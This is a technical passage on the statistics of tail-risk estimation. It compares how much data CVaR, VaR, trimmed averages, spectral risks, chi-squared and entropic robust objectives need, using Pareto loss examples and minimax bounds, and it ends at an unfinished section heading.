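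Relative error is the usual standard when the quantity of interest is itself extreme. *Efficient calculation of risk measures by importance sampling* (2009) studies simulation methods that generate rare events more often than they would naturally occur. Its criterion is that the standard deviation in the central limit theorem stay about as large as the risk measure while the tail fraction shrinks. An insurer setting a reserve may well want a figure accurate to within 10%. But a learner choosing between two models needs a small absolute error, because it has to determine which CVaR is lower. If the two differ by 0.1, an error of 10% of 6.96, or about 0.7, is too large to settle the choice.

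Relative multipliers also depend on where the losses start. If we subtract 1 from every index-3 loss, so that the smallest possible loss is 0, the absolute multiplier stays at 2,865. But the mean falls proportionally more (from 1.5 to 0.5) than CVaR does (from 6.96 to 5.96), so the relative multiplier drops from 133 to 20. For a Gaussian with mean zero, relative error in the mean is undefined. A relative comparison is therefore informative only when zero loss is a natural reference point.

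### When the variance is infinite

At a tail index between 1 and 2, Var(L) and Var((L − VaR)₊) are both infinite, so their ratio gives no multiplier. Necir, Rassoul and Zitikis (2010), in *Estimating the Conditional Tail Expectation in the Case of Heavy-Tailed Losses*, point out that the plain CVaR estimate cannot then have the usual Gaussian limit at any fixed α. To compare it with the mean, split each loss at the VaR:

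L = min(L, VaR) + (L − VaR)₊.

The error in the average loss is the sum of the errors in the averages of two parts, the capped loss min(L, VaR) and the excess over VaR. The capped loss never exceeds VaR, so the error in its average is of order 1/√n. The excess has the same tail index a as L, so the error in its average falls only as n^(−(a−1)/a), which is n^(−1/3) when a = 1.5. In large samples, nearly all the error in the average loss therefore comes from the excess.

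The CVaR estimate contains the same average excess, divided by α. On the same sample, then, the error of the CVaR estimate is approximately the error of the mean divided by α. At α = 0.01 it is 100 times as large. Reducing it by a factor of 100 at the rate n^(−1/3) takes 100³, or a million, times as many examples. In general, the absolute multiplier is

α^(−a/(a−1)).

At index 2 this equals 1/α², the ceiling for finite variance. At index 1.25 it is 10 billion for α = 0.01.

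Linton and Xiao (2012), in *Estimation of and Inference about the Expected Shortfall for Time Series*, proved that the error of the plain estimate, multiplied by n^((a−1)/a), converges in distribution to 1/α times a stable random variable, the heavy-tailed counterpart of the Gaussian in the central limit theorem. The limit depends only on the tail index when losses are independent, but for time series it also depends on how extreme losses cluster. Linton and Xiao therefore build confidence intervals by recomputing the estimate on many shorter stretches of the data.

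The error from the capped loss becomes negligible only slowly as the sample grows. At index 1.5 and α = 0.01, the capped loss has a standard deviation of 3.0. With 1,000 examples, its average has a standard error of 0.095, while the largest loss typically adds about 0.1 to the mean. With a million examples, the two figures fall to 0.003 and 0.01. At ordinary sample sizes, the mean therefore still has some error from losses below the VaR, and the actual multiplier is somewhat less than a million.

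The relative multiplier is much smaller. CVaR at index 1.5 is 64.6, or 21.5 times the mean of 3. If its absolute error is 100 times that of the mean, its relative error is only 4.64 times as large. Because error shrinks at the rate n^(−1/3), matching the mean's relative error takes 4.64³ = 100 times as much data. For every Pareto index between 1 and 2, the relative multiplier is 1/α, which is 100 for the worst 1%. This is lower than the 133 at index 3, but only because the mean has become so hard to estimate. At index 1.5, the worst 1% of examples make up 21.5% of the mean and cause most of its error in large samples, so estimating CVaR adds less difficulty.

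Extreme losses also make most estimates too low. At index 1.5, the limiting error is negative with probability 2/3 for both the mean and CVaR, because a typical sample contains too few of the very largest losses. Larger overestimates in the remaining third of samples offset this. In the simulations of Necir and colleagues, which include Pareto losses with index 1.5, the plain estimate falls below the true CVaR. At α = 0.1, the shortfall is larger than it appears there, because they give the true value as 12.5, while the exact formula gives 13.9.

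These results concern the plain estimate, and other estimators can converge faster if the tail has a regular shape. Necir and colleagues replace the largest observed losses with a fitted power law. Their limit theorem for CVaR with infinite variance is equivalent to the one for the mean, so the two quantities remain closely connected under this estimator. Hill (2015), in *Expected Shortfall Estimation and Gaussian Inference for Infinite Variance Time Series*, trims extreme losses. Trimming speeds up convergence but introduces bias, so Hill then estimates the part of the tail average that was removed. The lower bound for estimating the mean rules out such gains under a moment condition alone.

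### The cost of an unknown threshold

The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula is flat at its minimum, so a small error in the threshold hardly changes its value. Its slope in θ is 1 − P(L > θ)/α, which is zero at the VaR for a continuous loss. The curvature there is f(VaR)/α, where f is the density of the loss. Moving the threshold away from the VaR by a small amount ε therefore raises the formula by about

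f(VaR) × ε² / (2α).

The VaR estimate from n examples has a variance of about α(1 − α)/(n f(VaR)²). Substituting this for ε² gives an average threshold cost of

(1 − α) / (2n f(VaR)).

For the index-3 Pareto loss at α = 0.01, the density at the VaR is 3 × 0.01/4.64 = 0.0065. With 10,000 examples, the estimated VaR is typically off by 0.15, which adds an error of about 0.008 to the CVaR estimate. The sampling error is 0.46, about 60 times as large. The error from estimating the VaR falls as 1/n and the sampling error as 1/√n, so the VaR error matters less as the sample grows.

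The threshold error always lowers the plain estimate. At any fixed θ, the sample version of the formula is an unbiased estimate of its true value. The learner picks the θ that minimizes the sample version, so the result is on average below the true minimum. The formula for the effect of threshold error gives the approximate size of this bias.

Lovas and Tukora (2026), in *Robust Nonparametric Methods for α-Mixing Sequences via Median-of-Means*, use the same flatness to estimate CVaR from dependent data. The flatness is harder to see in other proofs. *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* (2019) writes out the error of the plain estimate for truncated losses, and the threshold error appears there twice. It is multiplied once by 1 and once by minus the sample's tail fraction divided by α, which is about −1, so the two terms nearly cancel. Bounding each term separately would miss the cancellation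 and greatly overstate how much the threshold error adds to the total error.

Whether knowing the VaR would help depends on how the learner uses it. The table compares four estimates for the index-3 loss at α = 0.01.

| Estimate | n × variance |
|---|---|
| Plain estimate, VaR unknown | 2,149 |
| Known VaR plus average excess divided by α | 2,149 |
| Average of the losses above the known VaR | 1,616 |
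| Sum of the losses above the known VaR, divided by nα | 6,415 |

Zwingmann and Holzmann use the last estimate as their comparison when they observe that estimating the threshold can reduce the variance. Suppose only 90 of 10,000 losses exceed the VaR, instead of the expected 100. With the fixed cut-off, the sum is missing ten losses that would average about 7 each. The plain estimate includes the ten largest losses below the VaR in their place, each a little under 4.64, and so avoids most of the error.

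When VaR is known, averaging only the losses above it gives a lower variance than the plain estimate, s²/(nα), because random variation in the number of tail losses no longer contributes. *Calculation of aggregate loss distributions* (2010) therefore warns that treating an estimated VaR as known understates the error in CVaR. It understates the variance by a quarter for the index-3 loss and by half for the exponential. A factor of two is worth correcting in a confidence interval, but it explains little of a multiplier of 199 or 2,865. The understatement also shrinks as the tail gets heavier and almost disappears at an index just above 2.

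### The Bahadur–Kiefer expansion

Mulumudi and colleagues extend this analysis from one model to a whole class. Their result is a Bahadur–Kiefer expansion, named after two statisticians who in the 1960s wrote the error of a sample quantile as a simple average plus a smaller remainder. For CVaR, the expansion splits the estimate's error into three parts:

- the error in the average excess over the true VaR, divided by α
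- a correction, (estimated VaR − VaR) × (α − P(L > VaR))/α
- a remainder that is small for every model in the class at once.

The variance formula comes from the average excess. The theorem assumes that P(L > VaR) = α, which makes the correction zero, so the whole effect of not knowing the threshold is in the remainder.

The proof bounds the remainder by comparing the formula's values at the estimated VaR and the true VaR. Part of the difference is the gap between the two thresholds multiplied by the sampling error in the tail fractions between them. Both factors are small, so their product is much smaller. The other part is the second-order change in the true formula when the threshold moves.

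The size of the remainder depends on how quickly the tail probability changes near the VaR. If moving the threshold θ a distance u from the VaR changes P(L > θ) by about u^κ, the remainder falls as n^(−(κ+1)/(2κ)), up to logarithmic factors. If the density is positive at the VaR, κ is 1 and the remainder is of order 1/n. If the density falls to zero there as the square of the distance from the VaR, κ is 3 and the remainder is of order n^(−2/3). As κ grows, the rate approaches 1/√n, which is the rate of the sampling error when the variance is finite.

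When the density at the VaR is positive, heavier tails slow the decay of the sampling error but not of the threshold remainder, so the threshold becomes a smaller part of the total error. With a finite moment of order 1.5 and no higher moment, the sampling error falls only as n^(−1/3), while the remainder still falls as 1/n. These rates come from Mulumudi and colleagues, and they suggest the opposite of the paper's abstract, where the threshold term is described as "essential" in heavy-tailed regimes.

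The paper also links flat minima to the case P(L > VaR) < α. The earlier example, with nine losses of 1 and one of 50, shows the opposite. Its minimum is flat at α = 0.1, where P(L > VaR) = α, but not at α = 0.2, where P(L > VaR) < α.

The expansion gives a weak numerical guarantee at moderate sample sizes. Consider the index-3 loss with 10,000 examples. If we treat the density as constant near the VaR and the error in the tail fractions as 1/√n, omitting the theorem's logarithmic factor, the bound on the remainder is about 6, compared with the direct estimate of 0.008. Much of the slack arises because the proof uses one error bound for all tail fractions, although the sampling error of a fraction near 0.01 is only about a tenth of 1/√n. The expansion is more useful for showing how the threshold error scales than for calculating it.

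### When the threshold does matter

The approximation needs a reasonable number of tail losses. With 100 examples and α = 0.01, the plain estimate is just the largest loss. For the index-3 loss, it averages 6.3, compared with a true CVaR of 7.0, and has a standard deviation of 4.3. The bias of 0.7 is therefore much smaller than the random error. With 20 examples, the estimate is still the largest loss, but it averages only 3.7, with a standard deviation of 2.5. The bias is now 3.3, which is larger than the random error, because most samples of this size contain no loss from the tail.

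A low density near the VaR affects the CVaR estimate much less than the VaR estimate. Zwingmann and Holzmann show that the plain CVaR estimate still converges at the rate 1/√n when the density at the VaR is zero, as long as the distribution function keeps rising there. If the density vanishes like the square of the distance from the VaR, the error of the VaR estimate falls only as n^(−1/6), so halving it takes 64 times as much data, compared with four times as much for CVaR.

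A complete gap in the distribution at the VaR is more serious. Suppose 99% of losses are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the other 1% all equal 100. At α = 0.01, CVaR is 100, and every threshold from 1 to 100 minimises the true formula. A sample of 10,000 contains about 100 large losses, give or take ten. The plain estimate is exactly right if the sample contains at least 100 of them. If it contains only 90, the worst 100 losses include ten close to 1, and the estimate drops to about 90. On average, the estimate is 3.9 too low, and this bias shrinks only as 1/√n.

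A learner who fixed θ at 100 in advance would have no error in this example, so the unknown threshold causes all of the error. Such losses could occur when a system either works normally or fails with a large fixed loss, and the failure rate equals α. Choosing α clearly above or below the failure rate moves the VaR away from the gap.

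## How other tail objectives compare

Most of the error in a CVaR estimate comes from the sizes of the losses beyond the VaR rather than from locating the VaR. How hard a tail objective is to estimate depends on how much weight it gives to the size of the largest losses. If it ignores size, a learner can estimate it even when the mean is infinite. If it gives extreme losses more weight than CVaR does, its estimates can converge more slowly, or it may have no finite value.

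### VaR

The error of a VaR estimate follows from counting. The fraction of n losses that exceed the true VaR has mean α and standard deviation √(α(1 − α)/n). Moving the threshold by a small amount u changes the tail fraction by about f(VaR) × u, where f is the density of the loss. An error of e in the fraction therefore moves the estimated VaR by e/f(VaR), and the variance of the estimate is about

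α(1 − α) / (f(VaR)² n).

For the index-3 Pareto loss at α = 0.01, the variance of the VaR estimate is 237/n, about a ninth of CVaR's 2,149/n. The variance formula for VaR contains no moment of the loss, so the standard error shrinks as 1/√n however heavy the tail is. At a tail index of 0.8, the mean and CVaR are both infinite, but the VaR is 316, and about 15,500 examples estimate it with a standard error of 10% of its value. *Calculation of aggregate loss distributions* notes that infinite-mean distributions have appeared in analyses of operational risk, the risk of losses from causes such as fraud and system failure.

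Counting also gives a confidence interval for VaR without estimating a density. With 10,000 examples and α = 0.01, the VaR of any continuous loss lies between the 120th and 81st largest losses with about 95% probability. CVaR has no comparable interval without some assumption about losses larger than any in the sample. The interval is useful because Dowd and Cotter's *Evaluating the Precision of Estimators of Quantile-Based Risk Measures* found in simulations that normal approximations may be unreliable at common sample sizes.

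For Pareto losses with an index a above 2 and a small α, CVaR needs about 2a²/((a − 1)(a − 2)) times as many examples as VaR for the same absolute error. The ratio is about 4 when a = 5, 9 when a = 3 and 80 when a = 2.1. *Value-at-risk versus expected shortfall* (Yamai and Yoshiba, 2005) also found that CVaR requires a larger sample than VaR for the same accuracy. *Why risk is so hard to measure* (Danielsson and Zhou, 2015) also found that VaR estimates are less uncertain than CVaR estimates, though it found risk forecasts extremely uncertain in small samples.

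Comparisons in finance often pair VaR at α = 0.01 with CVaR at α = 0.025, because the two are nearly equal for a standard Gaussian loss (2.33 and 2.34). The table gives n times the variance of each estimate.

| Loss | VaR, α = 0.01 | CVaR, α = 0.01 | CVaR, α = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 14 | 21 | 10 |
| Exponential | 99 | 199 | 79 |
| Pareto, index 3 | 237 | 2,149 | 465 |

With the wider tail, CVaR is easier to estimate than VaR for the Gaussian and exponential losses, but not for the Pareto loss. *Uncertainty Comparison Between Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall* also finds, using normal and Student's t distributions, that VaR does better when the tails are heavier.

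One paper, *Relative Bound and Asymptotic Comparison of Expectile with Respect to Expected Shortfall* (2019), disagrees and concludes that at extreme levels VaR needs more data than CVaR when losses are heavy-tailed. Its argument compares bounds on the probability of a large error, but a smaller bound need not mean a smaller error. Its simulations, at tail indices of 2.1 and 2.3, divide the estimate of an expectile by the estimate of either VaR or CVaR. An expectile is similar to a quantile but depends on the sizes of losses. An extreme loss raises the estimates of both the expectile and CVaR, so part of the error cancels in their ratio. The same loss has little effect on the VaR estimate, so the error does not cancel in that ratio. The simulations are therefore weak evidence about the error of CVaR on its own.

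VaR takes less data to learn than CVaR, but it can still take a lot at extreme levels. *On E-Backtesting* (2026) simulates backtests, which check risk forecasts against later losses, for a forecaster who understates both VaR and CVaR. In one heavy-tailed setting, it usually took 3,000 to 5,000 observations to detect that forecasts were at 60% of the true values, and the hardest case took more than 6,000.

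VaR puts no limit on the losses beyond its threshold. If two Pareto losses, one with index 3 and one with index 1.5, are scaled so that both have a VaR of 10 at α = 0.01, their CVaRs are 15 and 30, and a loss above 1,000 is a thousand times as likely under the second. Minimising VaR can also favour concentrated risk. If a bank lends everything to one borrower, who has a 0.9% chance of defaulting and repaying nothing, the VaR at α = 0.01 is zero, while the CVaR is 90% of the loan. If the bank instead spreads the loan over 100 such borrowers who default independently, the VaR rises to 4% and the CVaR falls to about 4%. Yamai and Yoshiba show the problems with VaR in two cases, a concentrated credit portfolio and exchange rates under market stress.

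A low sampling error does not make VaR easy to minimise. *Comparative Analyses of Expected Shortfall and Value-at-Risk* (Yamai and Yoshiba, 2002) points out that CVaR is easy to optimise, whereas VaR is not.

### Averages that drop the worst losses

A trimmed objective averages the losses that CVaR leaves out. If T is the average of the lowest 1 − α share of losses, then

E[L] = (1 − α) × T + α × CVaR.

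For the index-1.5 Pareto loss at α = 0.01, the mean is 3 and the trimmed average T, which drops the worst 1% of losses, is 2.38. This loss has infinite variance, so its sample mean converges only as n^(−1/3). Trimming restores the 1/√n rate, and because the variance of the sample version of T is about 9.1/n, about 160 examples are enough for a standard error of 10% of T. The index-3 loss has finite variance, and trimming reduces the variance of the estimate from 0.75/n to 0.40/n, which roughly halves the data needed for a given standard error.

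A trimmed objective drops a fixed share of the sample, so more data brings the estimate closer to T rather than to the mean. The trimmed mean estimator instead drops a smaller share as the sample grows.

*Learning Bounds for Risk-sensitive Learning* (Lee, Park and Shin, 2020) calls such objectives "inverted" and shows that they describe some existing training methods. In one method for data with wrong labels, two models train side by side and each passes the other its lowest-loss examples. The paper also computes how much a small amount of contamination at a single point can raise each objective. The effect on the mean grows without limit as the loss at that point grows, while the effect on the trimmed average has a fixed upper bound.

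One learning bound for losses between 0 and M is proportional to the steepest slope of the function that defines the objective. The slope is 100 for CVaR at α = 0.01 and 1.01 for the average of the lowest 99% of losses. These figures reflect only how many examples each objective uses, because bounded losses have no heavy tail.

### Spectral risks

A spectral risk is a weighted average of the loss quantiles, with weights that never decrease as the quantiles get worse. The mean gives every quantile a weight of 1, while CVaR gives the worst α share a weight of 1/α and the rest zero. Holland and Haress (2021), in *Spectral risk-based learning using unbounded losses*, use the fact that every spectral risk is a weighted mixture of CVaRs at different tail fractions. They note that spectral risks inherit CVaR's sensitivity to heavy tails.

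The smallest tail fractions in the mixture usually account for most of the error. For example, suppose an objective gives half its weight to the mean and half to CVaR at α = 0.01. For the index-3 loss, this objective equals 4.23, and its estimate has a variance of about 552/n. The CVaR half alone contributes 537/n, so including the mean hardly changes the sample size needed.

If the weights have an upper limit, the sample version converges at the same rate as the mean. For losses with a finite moment of some order above 2, *Stochastic Optimization for Spectral Risk Measures* (2022) gives an explicit bound on the mean squared error that falls as 1/n and grows with the square of the largest weight. For CVaR at α = 0.01 and the index-3 loss, the bound is at least about 3.3 million/n, roughly 1,500 times the true variance, so it establishes the rate but is too loose to show how many samples are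 needed.

If the weights have no upper limit, the spectral risk can be infinite even when the mean loss is finite. Suppose the weight is proportional to u^(−b), where u is the share of outcomes worse than a given quantile and b is between 0 and 1. The Pareto quantile at u is u^(−1/a), so the spectral risk is finite only if b + 1/a is below 1. With tail index a = 3 and b = 1/2, the spectral risk is 3. The largest of n losses is of order n^(1/3) and has a weight of order n^(−1/2) in the estimate, so it contributes an error of order n^(−1/6). Halving that error takes 64 times as much data, even though the spectral risk and the variance of the loss are both finite.

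Holland and Haress prove a guarantee for a learning algorithm that needs only finite variance, but it takes on the order of ε^(−8) examples to reach an excess risk of ε. This figure applies to their algorithm, which avoids gradients and uses most of its data to estimate the loss distribution, and is not a lower bound for spectral risk. The guarantee requires weights that change smoothly, so it does not cover CVaR.

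### Robust objectives with a χ² constraint

CVaR in its reweighting form belongs to a family of distributionally robust objectives, which differ in how they limit the adversary. Instead of CVaR's cap of 1/α, a χ² constraint limits the average squared change. If r is the factor by which the adversary multiplies an outcome's probability, then ½E[(r − 1)²] may be at most ρ. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, write the resulting objective as

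min over η of { η + √(1 + 2ρ) × √E[(L − η)₊²] }.

This resembles the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, but with the square root of the average squared excess in place of the average excess. Squaring the excess makes the objective infinite when the variance is infinite. It also makes the adversary weight each loss in proportion to its excess over η.

The smallest ρ at which the adversary can multiply the probability of the worst 1% by 100, as CVaR does at α = 0.01, is 49.5. The adversary can also choose other reweightings at this ρ. For the index-3 loss, the formula becomes η + 10/√η, which is smallest at η = 2.92. The objective is then 8.77, compared with a CVaR of 6.96. It gives weight to the roughly 4% of losses that exceed η, while CVaR gives weight only to the worst 1%. But it multiplies the probability of a loss of 100 by about 1,660, while CVaR multiplies it by 100.

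The extra weight slows convergence. When L has index 3, the squared excess has index 1.5, and the error of its sample average shrinks only as n^(−1/3). Halving the error of the χ² objective therefore takes eight times as much data, versus four times for CVaR on the same losses. The error shrinks at the usual 1/√n rate when the fourth moment is finite, which for a Pareto loss means an index above 4. Duchi and Namkoong assume finite fourth moments when they prove that the parameters learned under a χ² constraint are asymptotically normal.

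Their minimax rates concern losses between 0 and M and a family of constraints in which multiplying a probability by a large factor r costs about r^k. With k* = k/(k − 1), the best possible excess risk falls as

n^(−1/max(k*, 2)),

up to logarithmic factors. The χ² constraint has k = 2 and so achieves 1/√n for bounded losses. CVaR corresponds to the limit of infinite k, where k* = 1, and has the same rate. At k = 1.5 the rate is n^(−1/3), and at k = 1.2 it is n^(−1/6).

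These slow rates come from rare events, not heavy tails. In the lower-bound construction, the loss is M with a small probability p and otherwise 0. The adversary can raise p to p^(1/k*), up to a constant. At k = 1.5, an event with a probability of one in a million can receive a weight of around 0.01, while CVaR at α = 0.01 gives it at most 0.0001. A sample that misses the event therefore produces a much larger error than it would under CVaR. For a fixed distribution with enough moments, Duchi and Namkoong recover the 1/√n rate, so the slow rates are worst-case guarantees in which the worst distribution can change with the sample size.

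The protection can be worth its drawbacks. In one experiment, typewritten digits made up 10% of a training set of mostly handwritten ones. Training with a χ² constraint reduced the error on typewritten digits from 2.1% to 0.61% and raised the error on handwritten digits by at most about 0.2 percentage points.

Adding a χ² constraint on top of CVaR makes the tail even heavier. *EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals (2025)* shows that, for heavy-tailed losses, the worst-case CVaR under this constraint grows roughly as the square of ordinary CVaR as α shrinks. The adversary can raise a small tail probability to about its square root, which halves the tail index, for example from 3 to 1.5.

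### Entropic risk and tilted training

Entropic risk weights losses exponentially. For a tilt t above zero, it is

(1/t) × log E[e^(tL)].

For a Gaussian loss with mean μ and variance σ², the entropic risk (1/t) log E[e^(tX)] equals μ + tσ²/2. For an exponential loss with mean 1, it is finite only when t < 1. For a Pareto loss, it is infinite at every positive t and every tail index, because e^(tx) grows faster than any power of x. No moment condition (p, M) therefore guarantees that the entropic risk is finite.

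The sample version replaces the expectation with an average, so it is always finite, which can hide that the expectation is infinite. It is never less than the largest loss minus log(n)/t, so with heavy-tailed losses it keeps growing as data are added instead of approaching a limit. For the index-3 loss and t = 0.1, a sample of 10,000 typically gives about 1.5, close to the mean. In a sample of ten million, the largest loss is typically about 243 and the sample value about 82.

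*On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (Li, Beirami and colleagues, 2021) proposes the sample version as a training objective and allows t to be positive or negative. At t = 0 the objective is the average training loss. As t increases, the objective gives outliers more weight and approaches the maximum training loss, while a negative t suppresses outliers and the objective approaches the minimum as t becomes more negative. A positive t can still be useful for fitting a given training set, but with Pareto losses the objective's value on that set does not estimate any finite risk on new data.

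In *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk*, Aminian, Asadi and colleagues (2024) prove that training with negative tilt achieves the rate n^(−(p−1)/p) for the average loss when the losses have only a finite moment of order p between 1 and 2. For a small negative tilt t, the objective is close to the average of (1 − e^(−|t|L))/|t|, where L is the loss, which limits each loss's contribution to 1/|t|. The proof lets |t| shrink as n^(−1/p), so this limit grows as n^(1/p), the same order as the threshold for a truncated mean. Negative tilt is thus a smooth form of truncation, and the rate is the usual one for learning a heavy-tailed mean. The result gives no support to positive tilt, whose target can be infinite under the same moment condition. Mulumudi and colleagues cite the rate when reviewing risk-sensitive objectives, without mentioning the sign of the tilt.

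Robust objectives that limit the adversary by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log ratio between the new and original probabilities, are closely related to entropic risk and are also infinite for every Pareto loss. A lower bound in *Sample Average Approximation for Distributionally Robust Optimization with φ-divergences* (Li, 2026) implies that they can be hard to estimate even when losses are bounded. For losses between 0 and 1 and a KL limit of 1, every estimator that uses 2,000 examples has an error of at least 0.05 with probability at least 1/4 on some distribution. The same is true for an error of 0.025 with nearly 600,000 examples.

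### The worst possible loss

The most extreme tail objective is the largest loss that can occur with positive probability. It is infinite for a Pareto loss. For bounded losses it is finite, but no sample size is enough to estimate it for every distribution.

Like the lower bound for the mean, Li's proof compares a loss that is always 0 with one that equals 1 with probability p. Here the gap between the two targets stays at 1 however small p is, but a sample of up to 1/(2p) examples misses the rare loss at least half the time. No fixed n can therefore give a guarantee without outside information, such as a known physical limit or a lower bound on the probability of the worst outcome.

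The sample maximum can still be used to estimate how often larger losses will occur. For a continuous loss, a new example's loss exceeds the largest of n earlier ones with probability 1/(n + 1). Estimating by how much requires an assumption about the tail.

Li shows that several robust objectives have the same defect, including those based on total variation and on the Neyman version of χ². Total variation lets the adversary move a fixed share of probability onto the worst outcomes, however rare they are. The Neyman version reverses the ratio in the χ² constraint described earlier, which is known as Pearson's. For Pearson's version, Li proves that a finite sample is enough when losses are bounded. Whether a paper's "χ² robustness" is learnable can therefore depend on which version it uses.

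The table summarises the objectives for a Pareto loss with tail index a, with α, the tilt and the robustness limit held fixed.

| Objective | When it is finite | Convergence rate | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed average | Always | n^(−1/2) | The worst α share of losses |
| VaR | Always | n^(−1/2) | How far losses exceed the threshold |
| Entropic risk, negative tilt | Always | n^(−1/2) | Most of the size of very large losses |
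| Mean | a > 1 | n^(−1/2) if a > 2; n^(−(a−1)/a) if 1 < a < 2 | Nothing |
| CVaR | a > 1 | Same as the mean, with a larger constant | Differences among losses below the VaR |
| Spectral risk, bounded weights | a > 1 | Same as the mean | Any quantiles with zero weight |
| χ² robust objective | a > 2 | n^(−1/2) if a > 4; n^(−(a−2)/a) if 2 < a < 4 | Differences among losses below its threshold η |
| Entropic risk, positive tilt; KL robust objective | Never | None | Nothing |
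| Worst possible loss | Never; finite for bounded losses | None without further assumptions | How often the worst loss occurs |

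## How much data a learner needs

For a single model with Pareto losses, the CVaR estimate converges at the same rate as the mean, but with a larger constant. A learner has to compare many models, usually without knowing the shape of the loss distribution, so the data it needs depends on the minimax rate, the smallest worst-case error that any learning method can guarantee under stated assumptions. Comparing minimax rates at α = 0.01 shows that, in the worst case, CVaR needs 100 times as many samples as the mean if losses have a fixed upper limit, and a million times as many if they have only a finite moment of order 1.5.

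### Losses with an upper limit

Suppose every loss lies between 0 and B and the learner chooses among N models. For the mean, the smallest excess risk that a learner can guarantee is of order B√(log N/n). Mansouri (2026), in *The Privacy Price of Tail-Risk Learning*, proves that for CVaR it is of order

B√(log N/(nα)).

The effective tail sample size nα replaces n. The paper is mainly about learning under privacy constraints, but this theorem does not involve privacy.

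The upper bound holds because the average excess is small. When θ equals the VaR, the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula gives E[(L − VaR)₊] = α(CVaR − VaR), which is at most αB. Since the excess never exceeds B, its variance is at most B × αB = αB². The CVaR estimate divides the average excess by α, so its variance is at most αB²/(α²n) = B²/(αn). Using only the range of the excess would give a bound of B²/(4α²n), which is 25 times as large at α = 0.01.

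Bernstein's inequality uses this variance to give an exponentially falling bound on the failure probability. Allowing each of the N models a failure probability of δ/N then multiplies the squared error by a factor of only log(N/δ). The learner also has to fit the threshold to the sample, so Mansouri uses an inequality that holds for all thresholds at once. This adds a constant factor but no extra logarithm of 1/α.

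### Hiding an ordinary problem in the tail

Mansouri embeds an ordinary learning problem in a CVaR problem to prove that no method can do better. The ordinary problem can be any in which the losses lie between 0 and B and the goal is a low mean loss. In the new problem, each example comes from the ordinary problem with probability α and is otherwise blank, which gives every model a loss of zero.

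Since no loss is below zero, the active examples fill the worst α fraction of outcomes. The CVaR of each model therefore equals its mean loss in the hidden problem. The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula confirms this. If a is the hidden loss, then for θ ≥ 0 the formula gives

θ + E[(a − θ)₊] = E[max(a, θ)],

which is smallest at θ = 0, where it equals E[a]. For a negative θ, it gives E[a] plus |θ|(1 − α)/α, which is larger.

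Suppose some method learns CVaR well from n examples. A learner with 4nα examples of the ordinary problem could use it too. The learner marks each of n slots as active with probability α, puts an ordinary example in each active slot, fills the other slots with blanks and runs the method. The model it chooses has the same excess risk in both problems.

This works unless more than 4nα slots are active. With n = 10,000 and α = 0.01, the expected number of active slots is 100, and the probability of more than 400 is below 10^(−100). The CVaR method therefore cannot do noticeably better than the best ordinary method with 4nα examples, whose worst-case excess risk is of order B√(log N/(nα)). The upper and lower bounds match up to a constant, so the multiplier for bounded losses is 1/α.

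For example, with 1,000 models whose losses lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of bounded variables, shows that 2,120 examples are enough to estimate every model's mean loss to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. In the embedded problem at α = 0.01, obtaining 2,120 active examples takes about 212,000 examples in total.

A worst-case multiplier compares the hardest problem for CVaR with the hardest problem for the mean, which is a different problem. Suppose a loss equals B on 0.5% of examples and 0 otherwise. At α = 0.01, its CVaR is 100 times its mean, and the error in estimating the CVaR is also 100 times larger. Because the data needed grows with the square of the error, the multiplier for this loss is 10,000. This exceeds the worst-case multiplier of 100 because the mean of this loss is unusually easy to estimate. The hardest bounded loss for the mean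 equals 0 or B with equal probability and has about 50 times the variance of this one.

### Losses with only a finite moment

The embedding still works when the losses have no upper limit but satisfy the moment condition (p, M). Blank examples contribute nothing to E[L^p], so the hidden losses can have a pth moment as large as M/α without breaking the condition. The CVaR learner therefore has nα examples and a moment limit of M/α, while a learner who minimises the mean directly has n examples and a limit of M.

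For 1 < p ≤ 2, the smallest guaranteed error for the mean is of order M^(1/p) × (log N/n)^((p−1)/p). Substituting the new sample size and moment limit gives

(M/α)^(1/p) × (log N/(nα))^((p−1)/p) = (1/α) × M^(1/p) × (log N/n)^((p−1)/p).

Mulumudi and colleagues give this rate for CVaR. For infinite classes, their upper bound replaces log N with d log n, where d is the pseudo-dimension, a measure of how flexible the class is.

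For p ≥ 2, the variance is at most M^(2/p), so the error for the mean is of order M^(1/p) × √(log N/n). The same substitution gives

M^(1/p) × α^(−(1/2 + 1/p)) × √(log N/n).

The variance of the excess over VaR gives a matching upper bound. By Hölder's inequality, the second moment of this excess is at most M^(2/p) × α^(1−2/p). Dividing this by α²n gives the square of the same error for one model, without the log N. Splitting the data into a number of blocks proportional to log N, estimating CVaR in each block, and taking the median extends the bound to N models, for the same reason that median-of-means works for averages.

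Equating the errors for CVaR and the mean gives the worst-case multipliers:

- 1/α for bounded losses
- α^(−(1+2/p)) for p ≥ 2
- α^(−p/(p−1)) for 1 < p ≤ 2.

The bounded case follows from Mansouri's theorem, which covers only bounded losses, and the last case follows from the rate of Mulumudi and colleagues, which covers only p up to 2. The formula for p ≥ 2 therefore relies only on the substitution and the variance bound.

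Each multiplier is 1/α, for scarcity, times a factor for the larger losses the moment condition allows in the tail. With p = 4 and α = 0.01, the hidden fourth moment can be 100 times as large, so losses can be 100^(1/4) = 3.16 times as large. Offsetting this takes 3.16² = 10 times as much data. With p = 1.5, losses can be 100^(2/3) = 21.5 times as large. Because the error falls only as n^(−1/3) in this case, offsetting them takes 21.5³ = 10,000 times as much data.

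The table shows both factors at α = 0.01. The last two columns give the number of examples needed to choose among 1,000 models with an error of one tenth of B or M^(1/p), if all constants are 1.

| Assumption | Factor for scarcity | Factor for larger losses | Multiplier | Examples for the mean | Examples for CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losses at most B | 100 | 1 | 100 | 690 | 69,000 |
| Finite moment, p = 4 | 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 690 | 690,000 |
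| Finite moment, p = 2 | 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 690 | 6.9 million |
| Finite moment, p = 1.5 | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 6,900 | 6.9 billion |

At α = 0.1, the four multipliers are 10, 32, 100 and 1,000. Pareto losses come close to these worst cases because their multipliers have the same exponents, with the tail index a in place of p.

### Why the unknown threshold is not the obstacle

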